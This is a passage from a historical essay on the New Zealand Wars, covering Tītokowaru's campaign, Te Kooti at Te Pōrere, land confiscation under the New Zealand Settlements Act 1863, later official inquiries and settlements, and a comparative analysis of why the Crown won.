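The defeat badly damaged the colonial force. Hundreds of men deserted or refused to re-enlist. Von Tempsky's men would not serve under anyone else, and the government disbanded the unit. Some Whanganui Māori decided that Tītokowaru's mana (spiritual power and authority) was now greater than the government's, and they went home. In October the government dismissed McDonnell and replaced him with Colonel George Whitmore, who withdrew towards Whanganui. Tītokowaru's followers moved into the country the colonial troops had left, and his force grew to about 200 fighters, while Whitmore had 900 men at Pātea.

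Tītokowaru tried to tempt Whitmore into attacking him and failed. He then built a pā at Moturoa, near the township of Wairoa (now Waverley), and sent out raiding parties until Whitmore moved his base to the township. On the night of 6 November, Whitmore marched against the pā with 250 constabulary and 300 Whanganui Māori.

Moturoa was a barrier pā that ran across a forest clearing. The Department of Conservation gives its length as about 110 metres, though the measurements it quotes for the two halves of the line add up to about 100. The pā had a strong point at each end and a third where the line bent. From outside it looked half built, but behind the fence the defenders had a two-level firing trench and three low towers of packed earth. More rifle pits were hidden on the flanks.

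Whitmore sent Keepa round to the rear and kept one party in front to give covering fire, while Hunter attacked from the left. People had accused Hunter of cowardice over Turuturumōkai, and he was eager to clear his name. The defenders held their fire until the last moment, and within a few minutes most of Hunter's party were dead or wounded, with Hunter among the dead. Other defenders then moved into the hidden pits and shot at Whitmore's flanks until he retreated. NZHistory gives the government's losses as 19 killed and 20 wounded, and Tītokowaru's as one killed.

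The plan is much clearer here than at Te Ngutu o te Manu. Tītokowaru chose the ground and drew Whitmore to it, his builders hid the strength of the position, and he had enough men for both the trench and the flanks. But like Puhirake at Tauranga, he still needed an opposing commander willing to attack. Whitmore attacked a day after moving up, with nearly three men to each defender and without knowing what was behind the fence.

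Whitmore then shipped most of the constabulary to Poverty Bay, on the east coast, where another war leader, Te Kooti, had begun raiding. Between 18 and 24 November, settlers in the Rangitīkei district, south of Whanganui, built or repaired ten refuge redoubts. The capacities listed by the Department of Conservation total 880 men, several times the number Tītokowaru had at Moturoa. Another eight refuge redoubts stood near Whanganui. When Governor George Bowen offered £1,000 for Tītokowaru's head, Tītokowaru offered half a crown, an eighth of a pound, for Bowen's.

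### Tauranga-ika

Over the summer Tītokowaru's people built a much larger fort at Tauranga-ika, 18 miles from Whanganui beside the road north. It was about 140 metres square, with sides that curved inwards and a strong point at each corner. It had two rows of palisades, then a rifle trench with traverses, and tunnels from the trench to underground shelters. A tall watchtower stood near one corner.

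The Department of Conservation calls Tauranga-ika similar to Ruapekapeka in scale and defensive arrangements, but by its own measurements Tauranga-ika was roughly twice as large. The fort was an old-fashioned choice after the earthworks of 1864 and the forest fighting of September 1868. It needed hundreds of people to build and hold it, which suggests how much support Tītokowaru had gained.

Whitmore returned in January 1869 with about 800 constabulary, many of them new recruits from the South Island and Australia, along with cavalry and some 200 Whanganui Māori under Keepa. He also had two Armstrong guns and some Coehorn mortars. On the way, his scouts, who wore moccasins cut from a freshly killed horse, found an ambush in a wooded gorge, and the column passed through without a fight.

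On 2 February the constabulary dug in within 100 yards of the stockade. Towards evening the officer in charge of the Armstrongs began shelling the pā without orders, but did little harm to the people in the shelters. The soldiers sang in their trenches, and some of the garrison called out for more songs. The pā went quiet late in the night. Whitmore began moving men round to the rear at daybreak, and the advance party found it empty. Cowan, Ward and the surveyor Buchanan's *Plan of Tauranga-ika Pa* date the discovery to the morning of 3 February. The Department of Conservation dates it a day earlier.

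### Why his support collapsed

Most accounts treat the retreat from Tauranga-ika and the collapse of Tītokowaru's support as one event, but they probably need different explanations.

The best-known explanation comes from Kimble Bent, a British Army deserter who lived with Tītokowaru's people and was in the pā. He told Cowan that the other chiefs had found out about Tītokowaru's affair with the wife of one of them. They believed he had destroyed his mana tapu, the sacred power that protected everyone who fought with him, and a council decided to leave. Belich cautiously adopted this story, and NZHistory's *Titokowaru's Tauranga-ika pa* calls it the most likely reason. It fits a leader who owed so much of his following to ritual and victory, but Bent is the only known witness, and he told the story decades later.

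Whitmore could think of no reason "except fear" for the defenders to leave, but he also wrote that "no troops in the world" could have cut their way in against a determined garrison. He had been about to surround the fort when they left, so he had good reason to make it sound strong and the defenders timid. Cowan accepted Bent's story but thought the army outside and the first Armstrong shells were the decisive reasons for leaving.

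Māori had often left a pā when it was about to be surrounded, and the garrison had a recent reason to do so. In early January, Whitmore's force and Ngāti Porou had besieged Te Kooti at Ngātapa, a hill fort inland from Poverty Bay, and cut off its water. Many who escaped down the cliffs were later captured and shot. If the news had reached Tauranga-ika, no one there would have wanted to wait for Whitmore to surround them. This would explain the retreat without the affair, but it would not explain what happened afterwards, because garrisons usually left to fight somewhere else.

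According to Ward, some of Tītokowaru's allies had disliked the revival of whāngai hau and cannibalism from the start. They had reason to put up with it while he was winning, but after the retreat they left him "in droves".

Supply also mattered. G. W. Rusden, in his *History of New Zealand*, writes that Tītokowaru did not have garrisons for all his forts. A scouting party found Te Ngutu o te Manu strengthened but empty, and the troops dug up its large stores of potatoes and left them to rot. No account describes hunger at Tauranga-ika itself, and the evidence of it comes from the following weeks, when Bent and his companions lived on tree-fern pith, fungus and grubs, and did not dare light a fire by day. Powder and percussion caps were also scarce by then.

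Tītokowaru's people could still fight for a while, and on 18 February they caught ten constabulary men picking peaches across the Waitotara River and killed seven. But Keepa's men could track them through the forest and frightened them badly. Cowan calls these kūpapa "head-hunters", and NZHistory notes that the colonial side was as capable of atrocities as Tītokowaru's.

In late March Whitmore found Tītokowaru with about seventy fighters on a near-island in Te Ngaere swamp. Whitmore's men secretly made hurdles of saplings, laid them over the bog at night and crossed before dawn. In the village they found the magistrate Booth, who had called on the people to surrender, and two Whanganui chiefs from their own side. While Whitmore tried to find out what was happening, Tītokowaru and most of his men escaped. Cowan blames Booth's interference and the "duplicity" of some of the Whanganui men, who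 may simply have wanted to spare people they knew. Tītokowaru took refuge with Ngāti Maru on the upper Waitara and never fought again.

If Bent was telling the truth, the affair or some other blow to Tītokowaru's mana best explains why he suddenly lost his allies. The danger of encirclement is enough to explain why he left the fort. Hunger and Keepa's pursuit then made it very hard for him to gather another force.

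### How close did he come?

Belich calls Tītokowaru "perhaps the greatest war leader" either Māori or Pākehā have produced. He also argues that without Tītokowaru's own failings, Māori would have had a chance in 1868–69 of regaining their position of 1860, when he thinks the two peoples were equal. Ward admires the book but rejects this claim. He thinks Māori and Pākehā had not been truly equal since the late 1830s, and that leaders in a society built on kinship could unite for a time but could not sustain a larger organisation. Kūpapa from many tribes also opposed Tītokowaru. Hilliard says Wright takes a "soberer" view of the threat Tītokowaru posed.

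Belich's argument is strong for south Taranaki. With a few hundred fighters at most, Tītokowaru drove the colonists from nearly all the land between Kai Iwi, just north of Whanganui, and his own village. The colony had one main field force for two wars, and sent it from Taranaki to fight Te Kooti first. If Tītokowaru's allies had stayed with him after Tauranga-ika, the government might have had to bargain over at least some of the confiscated land.

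The larger claim is much weaker, because Tītokowaru avoided open country and the colony's strong posts and so had no way to take Whanganui, where the 18th Regiment was still in garrison. His victories inflicted about ninety casualties on government forces in two battles, but within three months the government had recruited enough men to come back stronger. He could not replace a lost season's food or find new allies so quickly. Even if he had won at Tauranga-ika, he would have faced another army while the settler population kept growing.

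### Te Pōrere, October 1869

Te Kooti Arikirangi, founder of the Ringatū faith, escaped from imprisonment on the Chatham Islands in July 1868. After his defeat at Ngātapa he moved inland through the Urewera mountains to the Lake Taupō area, where some of Ngāti Tūwharetoa joined him. In September 1869 he or his allies built two earthworks at Te Pōrere, on tussock land below the volcano Tongariro.

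The upper work looked like a British redoubt. It was about 20 metres square, with earth walls two to three metres high, a ditch round much of it and a bastion at each of two opposite corners. But the bastions stood at the wrong angle to cover the ditch properly, and the loopholes did not let defenders fire downwards. To shoot at attackers in the ditch, a defender had to lean over the top of the wall and expose himself. The lower work was a group of shallow trenches with a limited field of fire.

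Armed Constabulary and kūpapa attacked on 4 October and captured both fortifications, killing 37 of Te Kooti's followers. Te Kooti was wounded in the hand but escaped into the bush beside the redoubt.

The fort had no outer fence to hold attackers under fire, and it lacked the hidden flank pits and deep shelters that had protected earlier garrisons such as the one at Gate Pā. Te Kooti also had fewer people to build such defences, and the Department of Conservation lists a shortage of fighters among the reasons Māori built fewer pā late in the wars. This was the last attack on a prepared fort in New Zealand. Te Kooti kept moving and fighting in small parties until 1872, and the government never caught him.

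## Land confiscation under the New Zealand Settlements Act 1863

In the government's view, most of the land that Tītokowaru fought for in 1868 had belonged to the Crown since 1865. Governor Grey had taken it, along with much of the Waikato, under the Settlements Act, which he signed on 3 December 1863, thirteen days after the battle of Rangiriri. Māori call the confiscations raupatu. The British could lose a hundred men attacking a good pā and be held up for weeks, but the pā protected only the ground it stood on, and its defenders could abandon it because they had homes and gardens elsewhere. The government took those homes and gardens by proclamation, hundreds of thousands of acres at a time, from people who had won their battles as well as from those who had lost.

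### How the Act worked

Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act with little debate. Only two members of the House of Representatives spoke on the bill, and one of them, James FitzGerald, argued that it broke the Treaty of Waitangi. Parliament had no Māori members, although Māori made up about a third of the population. The word "confiscation" does not appear in the Act.

Before confiscating land under the Act, the Governor in Council, meaning the Governor acting with his ministers, had to be "satisfied" that a tribe, part of a tribe or "any considerable number" of its people had been in rebellion since 1 January 1863. The Act did not define rebellion or require a hearing. The starting date left out the first Taranaki war, which had begun over a land purchase that Grey had since abandoned.

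The Governor could then proclaim a district around any land that the tribe owned or occupied, and move its boundaries as he saw fit. Inside the district he could choose "eligible sites" for settlements and take land for them. Once he declared that the Crown needed the land, every other claim to it ended, including those of owners who had stayed at home or fought for the government.

Taranaki Iwi's web page *New Zealand Settlements Act* describes how the government proclaimed the district of "Middle Taranaki" in January 1865, from the Waitara River south to the Waimate Stream, and named Ōākura and Waitara South as sites within it. In September it added two more districts. Although the sites were smaller than the districts on paper, the government then treated the whole of Taranaki as confiscated, including the mountain. The Waitangi Tribunal has since found that the confiscations broke the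 Act, because the Crown had too little evidence of rebellion in the districts and took land that nobody could have settled.

Owners who had not rebelled could apply to a Compensation Court, but those living in the colony had to claim in writing within six months. The Act excluded anyone who had carried arms against the Crown, anyone who had "aided assisted or comforted" those who did, and anyone who ignored an official demand to hand over their weapons. On a plain reading, the second exclusion covered a woman who had fed her brother on his way to join the Māori King. The Governor appointed the judges and could dismiss them at any time. Successful claimants got a certificate for a sum of money, not the land, though in practice the government also paid in land grants and scrip (certificates exchangeable for land).

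The *New Zealand Settlements Amendment Act 1864* let the Governor in Council award compensation in certain cases where the court had refused it, and in 1865 Parliament allowed the Crown to give up land after an owner had claimed for it. Both changes could help claimants, but they also left more of the decisions to the government that had taken the land.

The Governor next had to lay out towns and farms for men who had agreed to serve as soldiers in return for land. The government had advertised those terms for the Waikato in August 1863, more than three months before it had any legal power to take the land, and the Act covered contracts made before or after it was passed. Any remaining land was for sale. The proceeds were to go first towards the cost of "suppressing the present insurrection" and founding the settlements, including compensation, and then to people who had lost property in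 the war.

The confiscated land looked unlikely to pay for the planned military settlements. Grey's first plan was for 5,000 military settlers, connected by roads, at a cost of £3.5 million. By October 1863 ministers wanted 20,000 settlers. In 1927 a lawyer acting for Māori valued the confiscated Waikato land at ten shillings an acre, which would make all the land first taken there worth about £600,000. Roads and towns would have raised its value, but it needed to rise several times over to cover the cost.

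Edward Cardwell, who became Colonial Secretary in London in April 1864, objected that the Act set no limit on how much land the Crown could take, could dispossess people who had not fought, and let officials decide in secret. He suggested limiting its powers to two years and having an independent commission choose the land, but he did not disallow the Act. In 1865 the New Zealand Parliament set 3 December 1867 as the last day for new confiscations.

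### The acres

The best-known figures come from a government inquiry that sat in 1927 under a senior judge, Sir William Sim. The Royal Commission to Inquire into Confiscations of Native Lands published them in *Confiscated Native Lands and Other Grievances* (1928), using the calculations of Lands Department officials for Taranaki and the Waikato:

| District | Acres first taken | Acres the Crown later bought | Acres returned | Acres finally kept |
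|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato | 1,202,172 | none listed | 314,364 | 887,808 |
| Taranaki | 1,275,000 | 557,000 | 256,000 | 462,000 |
| Tauranga | 290,000 | 93,188 | 147,062 | 49,750 |

The last column understates the loss in Taranaki and Tauranga because it excludes the land in the third column, which the Crown bought after declaring it confiscated. The sellers were therefore in no position to refuse. O'Malley calls the Tauranga purchase, at Katikati and Te Puna, "non-voluntary". If the purchases count as losses, Māori lost about 80 per cent of the area first taken in Taranaki, 74 per cent in the Waikato and 49 per cent at Tauranga.

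Returned land did not always go to its former owners, and it was not always much use. In an account retold by O'Malley, the Tauranga historian Buddy Mikaere says that the government left his hapū, Ngāi Tamarāwaho, a couple of tiny reserves, and that they squatted on confiscated land at the edge of Tauranga until the growing city pushed them off in the 1950s.

In the eastern Bay of Plenty the government proclaimed another 448,000 acres in 1866 and kept 211,060. In the end, the Crown kept a total of about 1.6 million acres, or 6,500 square kilometres, in the four districts.

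### Who lost land and who kept it

The people of Māngere, Pūkaki and Ihumātao, villages near Auckland, were relatives of the Waikato tribes, and many of them were old and infirm. John Gorst, an English official who had worked in the Waikato, wrote that twenty Māori policemen could have controlled all of them even in a revolt. In July 1863, as the army prepared to invade, officials told them, beginning with Tāmati Ngāpora, the Māori King's uncle, to hand over their weapons and swear allegiance to the Queen, or go south beyond the Mangatāwhiri. Nearly everyone chose to leave, saying they were part of Waikato and must die with their relatives. Colonial troops and neighbouring settlers looted what they left behind, broke up their canoes and sold their horses in Auckland.

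Two of the chiefs, Ihaka and Mohi, stopped with their people at the small village of Kirikiri. On 13 July a minister went there to see whether they needed food and to arrange for them to move on. That night Grey ordered troops to take them all prisoner. The soldiers caught Ihaka, who was ill, together with the infirm men, the women and the children, but let Mohi slip away with the able-bodied men. Mohi now had nobody to look after and good reason to be angry, and he began to fight.

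The Crown took about 3,700 acres from the three villages. It later returned nearly all of the Māngere land but kept 1,030 acres at Pūkaki and 840 at Ihumātao. The Royal Commission found that officials had done these people "a grave injustice" by forcing them into the position of rebels, and that the Crown should have taken almost nothing from them.

Ngāti Maniapoto, by contrast, lost no land. They had fought in Taranaki in 1860, and Rewi Maniapoto had led the defence of Ōrākau. In November 1864 Grey's ministers complained that his plan would punish people who were not guilty and "leave unpunished those who are guilty in the highest degree". Grey changed the plan but still took no Ngāti Maniapoto land. The usual explanation is that their country was too remote to interest settlers. The army had also stopped at the Pūniu River, which bordered their country. King Tāwhiao and his people, who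 had lost their own land, took refuge in Ngāti Maniapoto country.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Whakatāne, in the Bay of Plenty. The government confiscated land from Ngāti Awa after people there killed James Fulloon, a government officer, in July 1865 and others resisted the force that came to arrest the killers. The Waitangi Tribunal found that only two or three of about thirty hapū had been involved in the killing, and that the main military settlement stood on the land of the most innocent. The 1927 commission had thought some of the hapū were probably loyal, but decided it was too late to work out which had rebelled, and hapū that could not prove their innocence got nothing.

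### Holding the land

The government planned to hold the confiscated land by settling soldiers on it. Agents recruited them on the goldfields of Otago and Australia, and between December 1863 and February 1864 four ships landed 489 of them at New Plymouth. The government laid out 98,000 acres of military settlements in Taranaki, hoping the men would stay and farm after three years' service.

Many of the military settlers had left by 1866, and most of those who finished their service sold their land, so no more than one in ten remained. Maps showed eleven towns north of the Waingongoro River, but most had no houses. The province had no work for the settlers and no money for roads and bridges to connect their farms.

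In 1927, the lawyer for Māori valued the Waikato land needed for military settlement at £62,251. At his price of ten shillings an acre, that is about 124,500 acres, or a seventh of the land the Crown kept there. Parliament had justified the Act by the need for "settlers able to protect themselves", which by his figures did not justify keeping the other six-sevenths.

After the fighting of 1863–64, the colonists built blockhouses on the new frontier to protect soldier-settlers, according to the Department of Conservation. During the campaigns the army had mostly built earthwork redoubts, which were quick to dig and held many men, but timber works needed fewer men. Matakara, in Taranaki, began as a redoubt for 120 Bushrangers (colonial forest troops) and became a stockade for thirty. In north Taranaki the Crown built redoubts at Pukearuhe and Waiiti to secure land for later settlements. Both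 stood on wāhi tapu, or sacred places, according to Scoop's *Ngati Tama settlement becomes law*.

In the Waikato, the army and then the Armed Constabulary guarded a line of posts along the confiscation boundary for twenty years. The last new post of the wars was a constabulary camp at Kāwhia in 1883. Māori forces could not draw the colonists out of these posts to attack on ground Māori had chosen, because the colonists already held the land they wanted and could wait.

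### Creeping confiscation and Parihaka

The government could not occupy all of Taranaki at once, so it surveyed the land a section at a time, put settlers on it, and offered reserves to Māori who accepted its terms. Belich calls this "creeping confiscation". The surveys helped set off Tītokowaru's war in 1868.

After the war, large parts of Taranaki still had no settlers, and Māori moved back, often with the government's tacit consent. When the government wanted some of this land for settlement, it paid the Māori living there and had them sign deeds giving it up. Officials saw the payments as bribes to keep the peace, not as the price of the land. But to Māori, the government seemed to be admitting by paying that it did not own the land, which it had supposedly owned since 1865.

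Te Whiti o Rongomai, who led the village of Parihaka in central Taranaki with Tohu Kākahi, held that the payments proved the confiscation a sham, and that Māori could re-establish their rights by entering the land and ploughing it. By 1880 his followers were ploughing up land that settlers claimed, pulling out survey pegs and obstructing road builders, but they did not fight.

Tītokowaru joined them. Belich describes central Taranaki under the three leaders as "an independent state", but Alan Ward, in New Zealand Books, thinks this overstates what they had built. Either way, the government found the place intolerable because the ploughing challenged its title to all the land it had taken in Taranaki.

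In November 1881 armed police entered Parihaka, expelled about 2,000 men, women and children, and destroyed the village. Tītokowaru spent eight months in gaol. In 1886, old and frail, he joined another occupation of a settler's farm and was gaoled for another month. In its report on *Te Pire Haeata ki Parihaka*, a reconciliation bill, Parliament's Māori Affairs Committee later described the events as the Crown's attempt to destroy the community. Peaceful protest had kept the question of ownership open for sixteen years after the proclamation, longer than any pā had lasted, but like the pā it could not keep out an armed force.

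### Did confiscation shorten the war?

Those who passed the Act believed it would bring peace by filling the North Island with armed settlers. Events in the Waikato give this belief some support. The region had been the centre of the war, and the Crown never had to fight a second campaign there, although it did in Taranaki, Whanganui and the Bay of Plenty. The King's people had lost the farms that fed their army, and guarded posts stood between them and the land.

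The terms at Tauranga may have helped to end the fighting. In August 1864, six weeks after Te Ranga, the tribes put all their land in Grey's hands, and he promised to return three-quarters of it. The local civil commissioner reported that they were satisfied with Grey's generosity, but they had been defeated and faced an army, so they had little choice about what they told the commissioner.

But Grey issued his first proclamation over the Waikato on 17 December 1864, more than eight months after Ōrākau, so the proclamation itself cannot have won the earlier battles. Māori may have known before then that their land was at stake, since the government had advertised it, but that gave them a reason to keep fighting. FitzGerald warned Parliament that confiscation would drive every Māori, friend or foe, into "hopeless rebellion". Sir William Martin, the retired chief justice, pointed to Ireland,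 where dispossessed families had remembered their claims for generations. Cardwell expected hungry people to raid the settlements from the forest.

Ward accepts the substance of their argument and calls confiscation a "disastrous policy" that made Māori more militant. South Taranaki is the clearest case. Tītokowaru had spent 1867 marching for peace, and it seems unlikely that he would have gone to war in 1868 if the surveyors had stayed away. At Tauranga, tribes who had not surrendered tried to stop surveys outside the boundary the government had agreed to. This led to the Bush Campaign of 1867, in which government forces destroyed several villages.

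The Bay of Plenty is weaker evidence because fighting there began before the confiscation of January 1866, when troops came to arrest the killers of Fulloon and of Carl Völkner, a missionary. Later resistance in the region also had causes other than confiscation.

On balance, confiscation lengthened the war. It was the main cause of renewed fighting in south Taranaki and at Tauranga, and it gave no one a good reason to surrender early. In the Waikato it made defeat permanent, but the army had already won there, and the King's people had a refuge only because the Crown had not confiscated Ngāti Maniapoto's land.

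### Two official verdicts

The government gave the Royal Commission narrow instructions. Its three members could not question whether the Act was valid, and on the main question they had to ignore any argument that people who had denied the Queen's authority could still claim the benefit of the Treaty. They also had to value the land at its price when the Crown took it. They held hearings in nine places between February and May 1927.

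The Sim Commission found that the Waitara purchase had caused both Taranaki wars, that Wiremu Kīngi's people had not been rebels when troops drove them out, and that the Crown should not have confiscated any of their land. It recommended compensation of £5,000 a year. According to Te Atiawa's website, it also recommended a single payment of £300 for the wrong done at Parihaka.

The commissioners accepted the disputed claim that the Kīngitanga had planned to attack Auckland, and so thought some confiscation in Waikato was fair. But they found that the Crown had taken too much, and recommended paying £3,000 a year. They thought the Tauranga confiscation was justified. In the Bay of Plenty, they found that the Crown had taken slightly too much only from Whakatōhea, for whom they suggested £300 a year for higher education.

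The commissioners also refused to restore particular places that Māori had listed. The Taranaki list alone included 45 cemeteries, 26 pā and 64 weirs for catching eels and lampreys. They wondered what use a canoe landing would be to people "who travel now in motor-cars".

The Waitangi Tribunal, which began to investigate these claims in the 1980s, rejected much of this. In 1985 it found that the Tainui people of the Waikato had never rebelled, and in its 1999 Ngāti Awa report it found no rebellion there either. According to Scoop's *Te Raupatu o Tauranga Moana report released*, the Tribunal held that the losses in Tauranga were similar to those in Taranaki and the Waikato and that the Crown should settle on comparable terms. The Waitangi Tribunal (2010) then traced how Tauranga Māori kept losing land after 1886 through Crown purchases, public works, unpaid rates and the growth of the city.

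The two verdicts differ mostly because the two bodies could consider different things. The commissioners had to assume that anyone who resisted the Crown was a rebel with no claim under the Treaty, while the Tribunal's job was to examine whether the Crown had kept the Treaty. Even under those limits, the commissioners found that Taranaki Māori had done nothing to deserve confiscation.

### The sums

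The commission's payments were small. In Taranaki, £5,000 a year came to about two and a half pence for each acre the Crown had kept, and in the Waikato, £3,000 a year came to less than a penny an acre. At £3,000 a year, the Crown would have needed 140 years, without interest, to pay the £420,917 that the lawyer for Māori said it still owed in the Waikato. Parliament finally provided the £300 for Parihaka in 1944, and in 1946 it set the Waikato payment at £5,000 a year.

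Waikato-Tainui negotiated a new settlement with the Crown without going through the Tribunal. In May 1995 the Crown agreed to transfer cash and land worth $170 million, admitted that it had confiscated the land unjustly, and apologised for the invasion and for calling the people rebels. The $170 million works out at about $190 for each acre the Crown had kept.

How much of the loss the $170 million settlement repaid depends on how the loss is counted. If the Crown had owed £420,917 in 1865 and the debt had grown with compound interest until 1995, at two dollars to the pound, it would have reached about $140 million at 4 per cent a year, $480 million at 5 per cent and $1.6 billion at 6 per cent. The settlement exceeds only the first of these figures. They leave out the annual payments after 1946, which were too small to make much difference. They also leave out the much greater rise in the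 value of the land, the lives lost in the war, and 130 years of farming and trade that Waikato-Tainui could not do on their own land. The settlement therefore repaid only part of the loss, and probably a small part.

Other groups settled later. In 2012 the Crown agreed to pay $6.7 million to an iwi on the Waikato River that it admitted leaving "virtually landless". In 1996 the Tribunal reported that "the war has never ended in Taranaki", because people there still could not live with dignity on their own land. Two decades later, according to New Zealand Geographic, a deed settling the Taranaki claims was still going through Parliament.

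## What the campaigns have in common and why the Crown won

The table compares eight of the main fights. Most of the loss figures come from Cowan's list in *The New Zealand wars*, which he thought probably understated Māori losses in many cases. Wounded Māori were rarely counted, so the Māori column often gives only the dead. Percentages show losses as a share of each side's force.

| Fight | Time to build | Attackers | Defenders | Artillery | Crown killed and wounded | Māori losses | What happened next |
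|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ōhaeawai, 1845 | Up to 6½ weeks | About 600 | About 100 | Light guns, mortars, one 32-pounder | 114 (19%) | About 10 killed (10%) | Garrison left; British burnt the pā and withdrew |
| Ruapekapeka, 1845–46 | About 4 months | 1,180, plus 450 allies | 400–500 | 11 guns and mortars, rockets | 42 (3–4%) | 20 killed, 30 wounded (10–13%) | Peace, with no land taken |
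| Puketakauere, 1860 | Under 4 weeks, on old sites | About 350 | About 350 | Two howitzers | 64 (18%) | About 5 killed (1%) | British fell back on New Plymouth |
| Rangiriri, 1863 | Months | About 1,360 | At least 230 | Field guns, gunboats | 132 (10%) | 50 killed, about 180 captured | Cameron took the King's capital |
| Ōrākau, 1864 | A few days | More than 1,000 | About 300 | Field guns, hand grenades | 68 (under 7%) | 160 killed, 50 wounded (70%) | Pūniu River became the border |
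| Gate Pā, 1864 | 13 days | 1,700 | 200–250 | 15 guns and mortars | 111 (6.5%) | About 30 killed (roughly a fifth with the wounded) | Garrison left overnight; British returned in June |
| Te Ranga, 1864 | Begun that morning | About 820 | 500–600 | One 6-pounder | 52 (6%) | About 120 killed (20–24%) | Tauranga tribes surrendered |
| Te Ngutu o te Manu, 1868 | Existing village | 360–380 | About 60 | None | 50 (13–14%) | 3 killed (5%) | Colonists gave up land north of Pātea |

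The garrisons that did well had prepared positions that the attackers misunderstood, and a way out at the back. The defenders had no time to prepare at Te Ranga and no way out at Ōrākau. Building time alone does not explain the results. Ruapekapeka took the longest to build and still fell, while at Puketakauere Hapurona won the most one-sided victory in the table with pits that took a few weeks at most to build.

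Winning a battle did not let Māori keep the ground. The garrisons of Ōhaeawai and Gate Pā left soon after beating an assault, and Hapurona's people left Puketakauere within two months. A pā could inflict heavy losses on attackers, but the Crown could still choose whether to attack again.

### What a victory cost

At Gate Pā the British had 111 casualties among 1,700 men, or 6.5 per cent. Prickett estimates that about 30 Māori were killed or missing. His sources also name about eight wounded men who seem to have escaped, and at least one wounded prisoner survived. That makes about 39 casualties, or 16 to 20 per cent of a garrison of 200 to 250, and any unnamed wounded would raise the share.

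Gate Pā was unusual among the Māori victories in this respect. At Puketakauere and Te Ngutu o te Manu, the attackers lost a much larger share of their force than the defenders did. At Moturoa, the attackers lost 39 of 550 men, while Tītokowaru lost one of about 200. The comparison for Ōhaeawai is uncertain because nobody knows how many defenders were wounded.

Even so, Gate Pā did little for the Māori side because the Crown had so many more soldiers. In early 1864 it had about 11,000 imperial troops in New Zealand against about 3,500 Māori fighters (the middle of Wright's estimate), or roughly three soldiers for each fighter. To stop those odds from getting worse, Māori had to cause about three casualties for each one they suffered, and at Gate Pā they caused 2.8.

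That assumes neither side could replace its losses, but the Crown could. Cameron's force grew from 3,000 men in July 1863 to 12,000 in late December, or about 1,600 a month. At that rate, reinforcements would have made up for Gate Pā in two days. Suppose instead that the Crown received only a tenth as many men, 160 a month, and lost a battle like Gate Pā every month for a year:

- The Crown would gain 160 men and lose 111 each month, so its force would grow from 11,000 to about 11,600.
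- Māori would lose 39 each month and gain nobody, so their force would shrink from 3,500 to about 3,000.

After twelve victories in a row, Māori would face odds of nearly four to one. They could not count on recruits from their own population, because when a population is not growing, the young men who come of age only replace those who become too old to fight. New allies could help, as they helped Tītokowaru after his victories, but they could also leave, as his did.

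The calculation treats every wounded man as lost, though many recovered. It also assumes that the government would keep paying for reinforcements. In 1846, Grey instead made peace with Heke and Kawiti, partly because he needed his troops elsewhere. Tiring the government was probably a more realistic aim for Māori than destroying its army.

The real campaign went much worse for Māori than the imaginary one. Cowan's figures for the seven bloodiest fights in the Waikato and at Tauranga, from Rangiriri to Te Ranga, total 122 British and 427 Māori dead. The British dead were about 1 per cent of their 11,000 troops. The Māori dead were 11 to 14 per cent of their force by Wright's estimate of its size, or 9 per cent if it numbered 5,000, the figure in New World Encyclopedia's *New Zealand land wars*, a weaker source. The Māori percentages slightly overstate the share of fighters killed, because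 women and children were among the dead at Ōrākau and Rangiaowhia.

Totals for all the wars are less certain. Te Ara estimates that about 560 British and colonial troops, 250 kūpapa and 2,000 Māori opponents of the Crown died. *Remembering Our Māori Dead*, on newzealandwars.co.nz, also relies on Cowan and gives 736 British and colonial dead and 2,254 Māori.

### How each side learnt

Māori passed on new designs quickly. The missionary Richard Taylor saw fern-stalk models of Ōhaeawai in the interior long before settlers in the south heard about the battle. Messengers from the north had made them to show how the pā's defenders had won. In mid-1846 Te Rangihaeata built a pā near Wellington with many of the same features as Ruapekapeka, some 800 kilometres away. Simons wonders whether he also learnt from the settlers' forts in Wellington, which were much closer.

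Later changes probably spread through men who had fought in earlier campaigns. Waikato and Ngāti Maniapoto fighters went to Taranaki in 1860–61, where Māori used rifle pits outside the pā and a barrier line at Huirangi, and they then used both in the Waikato. The Department of Conservation regards Kaipopo, the Taranaki pā without a stockade, as a forerunner of Ōrākau and Gate Pā. Pene Taka Tuaia brought to Tauranga what he had seen in the Northern War.

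This way of learning depended on particular people, and battles killed many of them. The loopholes in Te Kooti's fort at Te Pōrere did not let his men fire down at attackers close to the wall, which suggests that he was short of experienced builders by 1869.

The British learnt more slowly and often forgot. Despard moved from storming to bombardment within a year, but in 1860 Nelson attacked Puketakauere without scouting the ground. Pratt then turned to sapping. Cameron, who inherited Pratt's staff officer Carey, went round Meremere and Pāterangi but still stormed Rangiriri and Gate Pā. Simons thinks the British mistake at Gate Pā was to give Puhirake time to build, and Greer did not repeat it at Te Ranga. In 1868 McDonnell and Whitmore repeated some of the old mistakes with new troops.

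The British could win despite learning badly because their best methods avoided the pā's strengths. Stronger roofs and hidden trenches worked well against shells and bayonets, but they were useless against an army that went round the fort and took the garrison's food. Māori could respond to the sap only by falling back to another line or by attacking the diggers in the open. The Department of Conservation concludes that in the decisive campaigns of the mid-1860s the Crown took the initiative and Māori responded.

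The Crown also built more forts than Māori did. The department lists 322 European works and 183 Māori ones, though it suspects that more of the Māori works are missing. In the Waikato, about 47 of the 59 European works were redoubts, most of them from the fighting of 1863–64. Māori usually built a pā to draw an attack, but British redoubts guarded roads, depots and captured land, so they were useful even when nobody attacked them.

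### Who knew more about the enemy

Simons argued in his doctoral thesis, *Military intelligence in the New Zealand wars, 1845-1864* (2012), that Māori usually had better intelligence than the Crown. They knew the tracks, the swamps and which tribes were friendly. The government did little to hide its plans, and Māori could follow them in newspapers and through contact with officials. They also watched the troops, got people into army camps, and received news from Māori on the government side.

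The British understood almost nothing about the country or their opponents when the Northern War began. Over the next two decades, the government collected reports from its officials, missionaries, settlers and Māori allies, and the army scouted with cavalry and river boats. Simons judges that this intelligence system was "moderately effective" by the end of 1864. Local guides could matter a great deal. James Edwards and John Gage, two men of mixed descent who had lived at Rangiaowhia and Kihikihi, gave Cameron's staff the details for the march round Pāterangi (*The New Zealand wars*).

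There is more evidence for the British side of this finding. Simons admits in his later book that there is almost no written record of Māori intelligence work and that oral accounts are rarely specific enough. In his review of that book, *Soldiers, Scouts and Spies*, O'Malley (2019) finds its insights on intelligence useful but thinks it favours Pākehā perspectives.

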